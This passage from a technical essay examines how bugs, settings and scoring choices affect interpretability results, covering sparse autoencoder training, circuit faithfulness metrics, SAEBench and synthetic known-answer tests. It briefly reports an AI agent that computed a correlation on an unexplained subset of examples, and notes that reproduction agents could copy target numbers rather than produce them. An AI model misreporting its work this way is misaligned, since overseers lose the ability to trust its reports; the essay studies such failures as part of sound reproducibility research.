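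The SAE subtracts the decoder bias from each activation before encoding it, so each weakly active neuron contributes nearly the same nonzero number on every token. If that number is −0.1 for each of 20 such neurons, and a latent gives each one a weight of 5, the latent's input falls by 10 on every token, just as if its bias had fallen by 10. According to Anthropic's hypothesis, the rare latents never learned a useful direction, so training kept pushing them to fire less. The same weights reduce firing for all of them, which would explain why their encoder vectors are so similar.

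Anthropic confirmed some implications of this account on larger models. If the account is right, the direction appeared under both seeds because both runs used the same language model and training method, and no bug in either program is needed to explain it. Nanda's rewrite exposed a weakness in the method itself, which Anthropic attributed to the L1 penalty killing latents too early.

Before Nanda's replication, another group had developed an SAE method similar to Anthropic's. *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* describes the similarity as "a form of replication", but both teams had followed the same earlier report on SAEs and could have repeated a mistake in it. The other group tied the encoder and decoder so that they shared the same weights, while Anthropic trained them separately. Nanda also trained them separately and, excluding rare latents, found a median cosine similarity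 of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder and decoder vectors. Tying the weights would have forced the similarity to 1, so a programmer who guessed wrong about this detail would have trained a noticeably different SAE.

### DeepMind's test of Anthropic's training tips

Senthooran Rajamanoharan, who had corrected the scaling of ghost gradients, also tested three changes to SAE training that Anthropic had recommended in February 2024. Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* reports that one sometimes helped and the other two did not.

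The helpful change concerned Adam, a widely used algorithm for updating weights. Adam follows a running average $m$ of recent gradients $g$:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1 - \beta_1)\, g_t$$

With $\beta_1 = 0.99$, a gradient's contribution takes 69 steps to halve, while with $\beta_1 = 0$ only the current gradient counts. This may matter for SAEs because a latent that seldom fires gets no gradient from the reconstruction on most steps, but the running average can keep moving its weights. Rajamanoharan found that $\beta_1 = 0$ typically gave better loss recovered at the same L0 and never saw it do worse than 0.99, and DeepMind made $\beta_1 = 0$ the default.

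The second tip was to let decoder directions have a length of at most one instead of exactly one. Anthropic expected the L1 penalty to push the useful latents' directions up to full length, because a longer direction allows a weaker activation. Useless latents would get no such push. With a small amount of weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights, Rajamanoharan found one cluster of directions near length one and another of shorter ones. The clusters roughly matched other measures of usefulness, but the SAEs performed no better or worse than before. Since the predicted clusters appeared, a bug that left the old constraint in place can't explain the lack of improvement.

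The third tip was to stop subtracting the decoder bias before encoding. This leaves the range of functions that the SAE can compute unchanged, as a line of algebra shows:

$$W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc} = W_{enc}\,x + (b_{enc} - W_{enc}b_{dec})$$

Any SAE with the subtraction has an exact equivalent without it that uses a different encoder bias, so the choice can matter only through its effect on training. SAEs without the subtraction were slightly worse with $\beta_1 = 0.99$, and the two versions performed about the same with $\beta_1 = 0$. Rajamanoharan found no setting in which removing the subtraction helped, so DeepMind kept it.

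Two teams with correct code could have reached different conclusions about this tip if they had used different values of $\beta_1$. So when a rewrite fails to show a published gain, it is worth varying the other settings before suspecting a bug. By then, Anthropic no longer saw a difference between the two values of $\beta_1$ in its improved training setup. Google DeepMind presented its update as preliminary results and expected some of them to be wrong.

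### TopK and gated SAEs at Anthropic

Google DeepMind developed gated SAEs and OpenAI applied TopK to language models, two of the best-known SAE improvements of 2024. In June 2024, Anthropic, a competitor of both companies, trained both kinds of SAE on its own models. Both reconstructed activations much better than standard SAEs at the same L0, and they performed about equally well.

A bug in DeepMind's or OpenAI's baseline could not have produced this gain, because Anthropic trained its own baseline. A badly tuned baseline is also unlikely to explain it, because Anthropic had put more effort into optimising its standard SAEs than into either of the new types. Its TopK SAEs also didn't yet include OpenAI's extra loss for dead latents.

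Anthropic still had a reason to be cautious, because the sparsity penalty it had tried in February had also improved the scores but produced too many dense latents. The team therefore counted how many latents in the new SAEs fired frequently:

| SAE | L0 | Latents active on over 1% of tokens | Latents active on over 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |
| TopK | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
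| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| Standard | 38 | 13 | 360 |

Anthropic wrote that both new types had more dense latents than the standard SAE. For the gated SAE, this is true at the 0.1% threshold but not at 1%, where it had 8 and the standard SAE had 13. Someone replicating the comparison with only the 1% threshold would have found the opposite for gated SAEs.

Next, the team scored 100 latents by hand without knowing which SAE each came from. They rated how consistently a latent fired on one pattern and how complex that pattern was, each on a scale from 1 to 5. They hid the weakest activations, because these look different in each type of SAE and would have revealed the type. They found no discernible difference in quality, and any real difference is probably slight. In an automatic test of 200 to 250 latents from each of four SAEs, the new types also scored as well as a standard SAE with much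 worse reconstruction.

In a TopK SAE with an L0 of 100, however, dozens of latents fired on more than a tenth of tokens and seemed largely uninterpretable. Anthropic's favourable assessment of TopK therefore applies mainly to sparser SAEs. The team also pointed out that an SAE can reconstruct activations better because it no longer shrinks them, even if its directions are no better. The replication makes it unlikely that a coding error caused the gain in reconstruction, but it doesn't show that the new SAEs explain a language model better.

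### Board positions in Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT is a small language model that learns to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves. It never receives a picture of the board, but earlier researchers had found that linear probes can read the board's state from its activations. Robert Huben used Othello-GPT to test whether an SAE finds the same information without labels.

Huben trained his own version of the model and first checked it with probes. Each of the 64 squares can be empty, hold a piece of the player to move, or hold an opponent's piece, which gives 192 facts about the board. He measured the probes by AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random true case higher than a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The probes reached at least 0.9 for 180 facts, all except the 12 about the four central squares. This check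 came before any SAE result and mattered because, if the probes had also failed, a poor SAE score might only have meant that the code was reading the wrong activations.

His first SAE had latents that reached 0.9 for only 9 of the 180 facts. Readers suggested training the encoder and decoder separately and using an earlier layer, and these changes raised the count to 33. His language model was also weaker than the original Othello-GPT, since about 5% of its predicted moves were illegal, compared with 0.01% for the original. But another group that had trained SAEs on the original model told him its results were very similar, so the weaker model was probably not the main reason for the low count.

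A researcher who knew Huben then used his code to test other ways of making an SAE sparse. *Research Report* gives the number of facts for which the best SAE of each kind had a latent with an AUROC above 0.9:

| How the SAE enforces sparsity | Facts found |
|---|---|
| L1 penalty (baseline) | 29 |
| No sparsity | 1 |
| Smoothed count of active latents | 38 |
| "Freshman's dream" penalty | 21 |
| Penalty on all but the strongest latents | 28 |
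| TopK | 34 |
| Leaky TopK | 45 |
| Number of active latents adapts to each input | 43 |

Leaky TopK leaves a fixed number of the strongest latents unchanged and reduces the others to small values instead of zero. Its lead over the L1 penalty, 45 to 29, looks large. The study includes three checks relevant to whether the code could have caused that lead.

First, all the SAEs used Huben's code and language model, so a difference between two codebases can't explain the gain. Second, the researcher retrained the baseline instead of copying Huben's score. Huben counted two latents separately even if both detected the same fact. By that rule, the new baseline scored 35, compared with Huben's 33. It scored 29 when each fact was counted only once. Third, an SAE without sparsity found only one fact, so the score responds to sparsity.

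These checks don't cover the code for the new methods. Leaky TopK needed its own activation function, which the baseline never ran. Nobody in the study rewrote that function or reloaded Huben's published SAE weights to see whether they still gave his score. A reader asked for the new code in order to reproduce the results.

The search for good settings also favoured the new methods. For each new method, the researcher typically trained a first batch of 8 to 16 SAEs, tested the promising ones, and then trained another batch. The baseline was a single SAE with the penalty strength that Huben had chosen. If the counts varied by chance around 29 with a standard deviation of 4, the best of 16 SAEs would find about 36 facts on average without any real improvement. This could explain the 34 for TopK and much of the increase to 38 for the smoothed count, but it could hardly explain the 45. The actual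 variation between seeds is unknown. The researcher described the study as a search for methods that deserve further work, and did not consider the results strong evidence against the L1 penalty.

A missing detail may also have weakened ordinary TopK. Its best SAE had 15.1% dead latents, while the leaky SAEs had none. One of the developers of TopK SAEs for language models asked whether the encoder and decoder had started with matching weights, because small TopK SAEs that start that way shouldn't have dead latents. The researcher had not matched the weights, and had not known of the developers' paper when running the experiments. Part of leaky TopK's lead over ordinary TopK may therefore come from the starting weights.

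Details can also change when later work cites a result. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* states that Huben found classifiers with high precision and recall for 33 square states. Huben used AUROC, and his 33 latents may include several for the same state. A programmer working from this summary would calculate a different score from Huben's.

### Reproduction by AI agents

AI agents that write and run code could make rewriting much cheaper, but their success rates are still low. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, gave four agents 100 machine learning papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference. The papers cover machine learning in general, not just interpretability. For each one, the researchers chose a single published number in advance and decided how close an agent had to come to it. These are the best agent's results for each kind of paper:

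| What the papers' authors had released | What the agent had to do | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | run the code | 41% |
| Code and data | train the model again | 27% |
| Data only | write the code from the paper | 15% |

Together, the four agents succeeded in 73 of 400 attempts. Their most common error, in 63 attempts, was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Failed attempts seldom ran short of computing time, using on average only 29% of what was available. The four agents did not include the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so stronger agents may do better.

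Agents fail so often that a failure is only weak evidence of a bug in the paper. Suppose 10% of papers contain a bug that makes their result impossible to reproduce, and an agent reproduces 15% of the sound ones. One failure then raises the probability of such a bug from 10% to only about 12%. Salunkhe and colleagues cite an earlier effort that reproduced 162 of 255 papers, or 64%, without the original code. If an agent reproduced sound papers at that rate, a failure would raise the probability to about 23%.

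A success is more informative, provided that the agent produced the number itself. The agents knew the value they had to reach and could have copied it, so a separate language model traced each reported number back to its source and gave a score of zero if the agent had taken it from the paper rather than from a run.

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an agent that reruns an interpretability project's experiments without access to the project's final report. A second agent then compares the results. They tested this system on 30 projects: ten attempts by AI agents to replicate published work, ten open-ended studies by AI agents, and ten projects by human researchers.

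More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, but a failed check doesn't necessarily mean that a finding was wrong. Each project faced several checks, and it failed a check if any of three runs found a problem. Many failures came from missing packages, trouble loading models or lists of the wrong length, which usually stop a program and so seldom produce a false gain. Human experts also examined each project and found 87 failures. The agent found 67 of these and 51 that the experts had missed. It agreed with the experts more than 80% of the time when it could run code, but only about 45% of the time when it couldn't.

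One of these projects had a problem that produced no error message. An AI agent had looked for the parts of a language model that complete acronyms, and reported that their outputs had a correlation of 0.66 with the full model's. All three reruns gave 0.72. Bai and colleagues found that the first agent had calculated the correlation on only some of the examples, without explaining why. Someone who saw only the two scores might have thought the method had improved, although it was the same.

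## Scoring the same result with different evaluation code

A score can change while the method stays the same, as happened with the acronym components. To find how much of a difference comes from scoring, a researcher keeps the trained SAE, probe or other result fixed and scores it with a second evaluation program. If the scores differ, one program may have a bug, or the two may compute different quantities under the same name.

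### One name, several computations

Most researchers measure loss recovered against zeros, but some use the average activation instead. This choice can reverse the ranking of two SAEs from different layers, as in this invented example:

| | SAE at layer 4 | SAE at layer 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss added by the SAE | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Loss added by zeros | 10 | 4 |
| Loss added by the average activation | 1 | 2 |
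| Loss recovered, compared with zeros | 99% | 98% |
| Loss recovered, compared with the average | 90% | 96% |

Much of the activation at layer 4 is the same on every token. Replacing the activation with zeros removes this constant part, while replacing it with the average keeps it, so the two replacements do very different amounts of damage.

The ranking can't reverse in this way at a single layer of one model, provided both SAEs run on the same text. If an SAE adds $d$ to the loss and the zeros or averages add $D$, the score is $1 - d/D$. Both SAEs have the same $D$, so the one with the smaller $d$ always scores higher. Changing $D$ changes only the size of the gap between their scores. Two SAEs at layer 4 that add 0.10 and 0.20 would score 99% and 98% compared with zeros, but 90% and 80% compared with the average.

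This argument holds only if $D$ is positive. In the part of Gemma-7B where replacing activations with their average lowered the loss, $D$ would be negative, and the worse SAE would get the higher score.

Explained variance has no such protection. Some programs add up the squared errors over the whole dataset before dividing, while others divide for each token and then average:

$$EV_{dataset} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \mu \rVert^2} \qquad\qquad EV_{token} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{\lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert^2}{\lVert x_i - \mu \rVert^2}$$

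Here $\mu$ is the average activation and $N$ is the number of tokens. Suppose one token's activation has a squared distance of 100 from the average and another's has 1. SAE A has squared errors of 10 and 1 on these tokens, and SAE B has 20 and 0.2. Over the dataset, A explains 89% of the variance and B explains 80%. Averaged per token, A explains 45% and B still explains 80%. The order of averaging also mattered in the first-token example, but here it changes which SAE scores higher at the same layer. The per-token version can also give extreme values, because an activation very close to the average makes the denominator almost zero.

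Evaluation programs differ in which token positions they count when computing L0. Including padding lowers L0, as described earlier, while including the start token can raise it. If an SAE has 60 active latents on each of 127 ordinary tokens and 2,000 on the start token, its L0 is 60 without the start token and about 75 with it. Since researchers compare SAEs at equal L0, an error in L0 also changes which baseline they compare the new SAE with. If its true L0 is 60 but its reported L0 is 30, they will compare it with baselines that use half as many latents and therefore reconstruct worse.

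### How far circuit scores can move

A circuit is a subset of a language model's components that, according to the researchers who propose it, performs a particular task. To measure its faithfulness, they usually disable the rest of the model and see how much of the original behaviour remains. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices in such a test:

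| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Size of the parts | whole layers, attention heads, neurons or SAE latents |
| What to disable | a part's entire output, its connection to one later part, or a full path from input to output |
| What to put in its place | zeros, noise, an average, or the activation from another prompt |
| Token positions | all of them, or only those the circuit doesn't use |
| Direction | damage a normal run, or repair a run on an altered prompt |
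| Which parts | the circuit, or everything outside it |

The seven earlier studies they reviewed used seven different combinations.

The main case is a circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2. It completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the name Mary. Wang and colleagues reported a score of 87%, which is the circuit's logit difference between the right and wrong names divided by the full model's.

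Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in several ways. Disabling connections instead of whole outputs raised the score substantially. Using activations from other prompts instead of averages lowered the score, although the difference was statistically significant only when whole outputs were disabled. Disabling parts at every token position also lowered the score. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, which means the circuit ranked the wrong name above the correct one.

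Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular token positions, but tested it by disabling whole outputs. The test that best matches their description gave a median score well over 100%, meaning the circuit gave the right name a larger advantage than the full model did. Something outside the circuit must normally reduce that advantage.

The score also depends on whether the code averages logit differences before or after converting them to percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 divided by 2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they calculated the percentages first, and a few single prompts reached tens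 of thousands of percent. They concluded that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts.

They also retested a circuit that recalls which sport an athlete plays. Replacing all of the model's activations with averages leaves about 33% of answers correct, the rate for guessing among three sports. When the replacement activations came from another prompt, the circuit scored 0%. That prompt always named an athlete from a different sport, so its activations pushed the model towards a wrong answer. The researchers who found the circuit wanted to locate where the model recalls the sport, not to find every part involved, so this result doesn't refute them.

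In another case, the choice of test made working algorithms look faulty. Conmy and colleagues tested three algorithms for finding circuits on tiny models compiled from known programs. In one model, one connection carries only token positions. Replacing its activation with zeros destroys this information, but replacing it with the activation from another prompt of the same length changes nothing, because the positions are the same. The list of correct connections assumed zeros, while the algorithms used activations from other prompts or approximated that method. They therefore seemed to miss a connection that had no effect under their method. When Miller and colleagues used a list that matched the method, all three algorithms recovered the circuits perfectly. They also changed two of the algorithms to work on connections, but the third already did, so this change can't explain the third's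 improvement.

All of these differences can arise without a bug. Zero ablation tests whether a circuit can do the whole task, including working out that the next word should be a name, while mean ablation tests only whether it picks the right name once the rest of the model has supplied that context. Someone who reimplements a circuit and gets 60% instead of 87% therefore has to match all six choices, the prompts and the order of averaging before suspecting the code.

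Such scores can still vary widely in later work. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 0.07 for one circuit and 3.48 for another, where 1 would match the full model. Its scoring code for the small model Pythia-70M also included the embedding and the first layer's features in every circuit, whether or not the search had selected them, so a program that left them out would be scoring a different circuit.

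### SAEBench

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) removed many of these differences for SAEs by training and scoring them all with the same code. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, with three sizes and six target values of L0. All were trained on the same data in the same order. The scoring code measures loss recovered against a baseline that replaces activations with zeros. It also leaves out start, end and padding tokens, because some published SAEs, such as Gemma Scope's, were never trained on them.

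SAEBench has eight metrics. Besides loss recovered and an automatic rating of interpretability, they include:

- **Sparse probing:** whether a probe can detect a concept from one or a few latents.
- **Absorption:** whether a general latent has gaps that more specific latents fill. For example, a latent for words starting with S may stay off for "short" because a latent for "short" already covers it.
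- **RAVEL:** whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, and leave others alone, such as the language people speak there.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR):** whether deleting a few latents can stop a classifier of professions from relying on gender.
- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP):** whether deleting the latents for one class harms only that class's probe.

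Below an L0 of 100, BatchTopK had the best reconstruction, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, gated, Matryoshka, P-annealing and ReLU SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs train nested groups of latents so that the smaller groups learn general concepts and the larger ones add detail. Although they ranked fifth in reconstruction, in the usual L0 range they did best on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP, and best or nearly best on sparse probing. The five designs developed mainly to improve reconstruction were often hard to distinguish on the other metrics.

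Reconstruction gains had some value, since all six newer designs beat ReLU SAEs on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP. But among the newer designs, better reconstruction did not predict better results on the other metrics. For example, Gated SAEs beat P-annealing on loss recovered but did worse on absorption. Matryoshka's advantage on SCR did not appear on the smaller model, Pythia-160M.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024), the project's first announcement, reported that ReLU SAEs suffered less from absorption than other designs. The maintainers corrected this finding in March 2025. After they switched to a better training recipe from Anthropic, ReLU SAEs had the most absorption. They believe the old SAEs had looked good because many of their latents were dead.

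That explanation is plausible, but the metric also changed. The December version counted absorption only if another latent accounted for at least 40% of the probe's signal, while the 2025 paper has no such minimum and also counts partial absorption. Scoring both sets of SAEs with both versions of the metric, as in the two-by-two design described earlier, would show how much of the reversal came from the training.

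### The same code with another seed

The same evaluation code can give an SAE different scores on different runs, because choosing examples and training probes both involve randomness. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), one of SAEBench's developers, ran SAEBench five times with different seeds on one Gemma Scope SAE. Chanin calculated that two single scores must differ by about 3.9 times the standard deviation of those five scores before the difference is unlikely to be chance.

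| Metric | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents deleted | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP, the threshold is almost as large as the score. Fixing the seed makes the program print the same number every time, but that number still depends on the choice of seed.

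The first two rows show the same SAE under two versions of sparse probing, both of which are now in SAEBench. With five latents, the older version gives a score 0.052 higher, several times the smallest reliable difference. With one latent, the older version gives the lower score, 0.722 compared with 0.763, so subtracting a fixed amount can't convert one version's scores into the other's.

Chanin recommends against using SCR and TPP. When the code deleted 500 latents, both scores fell during training, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. SCR also fell for two of four SAEs when the code deleted only 10 latents. This weakens part of the case for Matryoshka SAEs, since they led on both metrics. Their results on absorption and RAVEL don't depend on SCR or TPP.

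Small improvements are even harder to detect. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design with three seeds each, and only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants. Four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the remaining scores, including some versions of SCR and TPP, a different variant scored best with each seed.

### Three scores for one language model

A 2023 dispute about general language model tests shows why researchers want common scoring code. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard gave Meta's LLaMA models much lower scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, than Meta had published. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares three programs that score the test. The original code checks which of the letters A to D the model gives the highest probability. Stanford's HELM lets the model generate an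 answer and checks whether it is the right letter. The Evaluation Harness, which the leaderboard used, compared the probabilities of the full answers, including their text. The prompts also differed slightly.

| Model | Original | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 0.262 | 0.256 | 0.333 |

LLaMA 65B beat Falcon 40B in the first two programs and lost to it in the third. GPT-NeoX scored close to the 0.25 expected from guessing in the first two and did better in the third. Someone who had reproduced LLaMA 65B perfectly and scored it with the Harness would have seen 0.488 instead of the published figure, and would probably have looked for a bug in the training code.

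There may also have been a real bug. In a discussion on Hugging Face, users traced some of LLaMA's disadvantage to the way the Harness split the question and answer into tokens. They reported that the scores looked normal after two fixes. The Harness maintainers also changed its method to match the original code.

Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) still describes MMLU scores as difficult to compare, even after the dispute. To address this, it uses the same simple prompts for every model and publishes all the prompts and predictions, so others can rescore the answers without running the models again.

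### When everyone uses the same scorer

Shared evaluation code makes it much easier to compare methods. The developer of a new SAE can run SAEBench on it and compare its results with those of existing SAEs, without rewriting eight metrics or guessing what an earlier paper meant by explained variance. Checking and correcting one program also takes less work than checking a separate program for every paper.

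The drawback of a shared evaluation program is that a bug in it affects every result. If the bug lowers all scores equally, the ranking stays the same. But the tokenization bug in the Harness seemed to affect only LLaMA models, so it could change the ranking. After correcting the MMLU code, Hugging Face had to rerun the entire leaderboard.

A bug is also harder to notice when everyone uses the same evaluation code. The leaderboard's users became suspicious because Meta had reported a higher score for LLaMA using a different program. If Meta had used the Harness too, its score would have been just as low.

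According to SAE Bench's *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the full set of tests takes about 115 minutes for one SAE with 16,000 latents on an RTX 3090 graphics card, not counting setup. Rescoring 200 such SAEs would take about 16 days on one card. The maintainers also keep a frozen version of the code that reproduces the paper's results. It is useful for checking the published numbers, but it also preserves any bugs in the code that produced them.

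Shared scoring code can't catch every mistake in the code that users supply. SAEBench accepts any SAE that has an encoding and a decoding function. If an SAE was trained on rescaled activations and its encoding function omits the rescaling, the score won't reflect the SAE as trained, even if SAEBench's own code is correct.

A researcher who uses one shared program for the main comparison can still write a second scorer for a few simple metrics. L0 and loss recovered are good candidates because they need no labelled data or trained probes, and SAEBench's version takes about nine minutes per SAE. Different code doesn't always produce different scores. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* found that evaluation libraries use different prompts and settings even for simple tests, yet developers' published scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, matched independent runs.

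## Tests with a known answer and tests with nothing to find

A second scorer can confirm that the first computes L0 or loss recovered correctly, but neither can show what score a correct SAE should have reached, because nobody knows which features a language model uses. Researchers can get around this by using tests whose correct result they know in advance. In a known-answer test, they plant features in synthetic data and check whether the code finds them. In a null control, they remove whatever the method is supposed to detect and check whether the score falls to chance.

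### Planting directions and looking for them

To test an SAE, a researcher draws a set of random directions and makes each artificial activation by adding up a few of them with random strengths. The SAE trains on the sums alone. The researcher then compares its decoder directions $d_j$ with the $m$ planted directions $f_i$, often by mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS):

$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_j \cos(f_i, d_j)$$

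For each planted direction, the code finds the most similar decoder direction, then averages these best matches. Here is an invented example with three directions in two dimensions:

| Planted direction | Cosine with (1, 0) | Cosine with (0.6, 0.8) | Cosine with (−0.8, −0.6) | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 | −0.8 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| (−0.6, −0.8) | −0.6 | −1 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

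The MMCS is 2.76/3, or 0.92. The second decoder direction is the exact opposite of the third planted one. Latents are never negative, so the second latent can't represent that feature, but code that ignored the sign would count this as a perfect match and report 0.93. The score should also be compared with chance, which is 0.61 on average for three random decoder directions in two dimensions.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave four types of SAE the correct number of latents and L0. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 planted directions had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.8. When some directions were much more common than others, all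 four types explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three only 7–9%, almost all of them common ones.

TopK's success in the first test shows that the task is solvable. Its lead over BatchTopK is surprising, because the two differ mainly in whether the limit on active latents applies to each activation or to a whole batch. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the lead to TopK's stricter limit. But the number of planted directions varies from one activation to the next, which should suit BatchTopK. A bug or an unsuitable setting in the BatchTopK code could also explain the result, and running another implementation on the same data would help check this.

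Poor settings alone can make correct code fail a test with a known answer. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) planted 512 directions in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. Ordinary SAEs recovered the directions almost perfectly, but only with enough latents and an L1 coefficient in a middle range. A programmer whose SAE fails should therefore try other coefficients before searching for a bug.

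### DeepMind's toy models and compiled programs

In April 2024, Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind described two attempts to use known answers to find better ways of training SAEs. He considered both largely unsuccessful.

The first used Anthropic's toy models of superposition, small networks that store more features than they have dimensions. SAEs usually recovered the features perfectly, and the results changed abruptly when the SAE's width reached the true number of features. The team had never seen such a clean change on language models. The toy SAEs also seldom needed resampling or ghost gradients, which SAEs on language models usually need. A toy test therefore can't show which remedy for dead latents works best, and it could miss a bug in the remedy. Joseph Bloom's faulty ghost gradients, for example, would probably have passed, because few latents would have needed reviving. Recovery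 became harder when there were many more features per dimension, but Smith wasn't sure how meaningful this was.

The second attempt used Tracr, a program that compiles simple algorithms into transformer weights. Tracr gives each variable in the algorithm its own dimension, so researchers know what every number in an activation means. That makes Tracr a reasonable sanity check, but the SAE's task is too easy because the activations are already sparse and contain no superposition.

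To create superposition, the team tried to compress Tracr's activations into fewer dimensions with a learned matrix. If the matrix had too much freedom, the compressed model could learn a different computation from the one in the program, and the team would no longer know the right answer. In one example from the original Tracr paper, a 14-dimensional model still had a fairly low loss when compressed to seven or more dimensions. But the compressed models made mistakes, while the original algorithm makes none, so Smith doubted that they still ran the same algorithm.

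He also came to doubt that superposition is natural in such a model. A language model can let two tasks share dimensions because they seldom occur in the same text, but a Tracr model performs only one task and needs all its variables at once, so they would interfere with each other if they shared dimensions. The team gave up on compressing Tracr models. It still thought uncompressed ones might serve as a sanity check, but made this a low priority.

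### A larger synthetic benchmark

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tried to make planted data more like a language model's activations. Their standard dataset has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some features tend to occur together, and 10,880 features form trees in which a specific feature, such as a breed of dog, can be active only if a more general one is. The SAEs have 4,096 latents, far fewer than there are features, because the same is probably true of SAEs for language models. Training an SAE on this dataset takes 15 to 20 minutes on an H100 graphics card.

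One of the scores, F1, treats each latent as a detector for the planted feature it matches best. It is the harmonic mean of precision (how often the feature is present when the latent fires) and recall (how often the latent fires when the feature is present). Matryoshka SAEs scored highest, at about 0.88. Logistic regression probes trained on the same activations averaged 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained the information needed to detect those features.

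The benchmark reproduces several results from language models. Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents despite poor reconstruction, as they did on several SAEBench metrics. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one after another, showed the opposite pattern. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more of the variance but matched the planted features less well. On a language model, only the rise in explained variance would have been visible, and it would have looked like an improvement.

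This makes the benchmark a better guide to language models than the earlier toy models, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't want it to replace tests on real language models. Its features are straight directions by construction, and nobody knows how many features it should have or how strongly they should overlap.

Results can also differ on the same benchmark. Korznikov and colleagues tested four types of SAE and found that Matryoshka had the lowest MMCS, at 0.31 with an L0 of 20, compared with 0.64 for TopK. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested five types, not including TopK, and found that Matryoshka matched the planted directions best. Their score allows each latent to match only one feature and ignores the sign, and the training settings differed too. Scoring both groups' trained SAEs with both programs would show whether the disagreement comes from training or scoring.

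Tests with a known answer can check both SAEs and the metrics used to score them. For his study of SAE benchmarks, Chanin built a perfect SAE from planted directions and their true strengths. He also built three broken ones, two with random weights and one with its decoder directions shuffled. A sound overall measure of quality should rank the perfect SAE first. The shuffled SAE can also expose bugs in the scoring code. Its encoder is intact, so any score that uses only the latents' activations, such as sparse probing, should stay exactly the same, while reconstruction should become much worse.

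### Random labels for probes

A probe may score well because it has learned the task itself, without relying on what the language model has computed. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a part-of-speech probe that learns to recognise the word "walk" and label it a verb. It would get most cases right without any information about the word's role in the sentence.

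Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a null control for probes. The researcher assigns a random part of speech to every word in the vocabulary and relabels the dataset accordingly, so if "walk" is assigned "adjective", it is labelled an adjective everywhere. The researcher then trains the same kind of probe on the new labels, which it can learn only by memorising words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. For parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than multi-layer probes of similar accuracy.

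Accuracy on this control should stay above chance, because words from the training text reappear in the test text with the same labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes the control only as assigning random labels to inputs. A programmer who took this to mean a new label for each occurrence of a word would get control accuracy near chance, and therefore a much higher selectivity for the same probe.

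Even with the right labels, the result can be hard to interpret. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that prompts the language model reached 74.48% accuracy on random parts of speech, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the study by this measure, although other tests in the study had suggested the opposite. The researchers therefore questioned the assumption that activations cannot contain random labels. An activation usually reveals which word it came from, and in this control the word determines the label.

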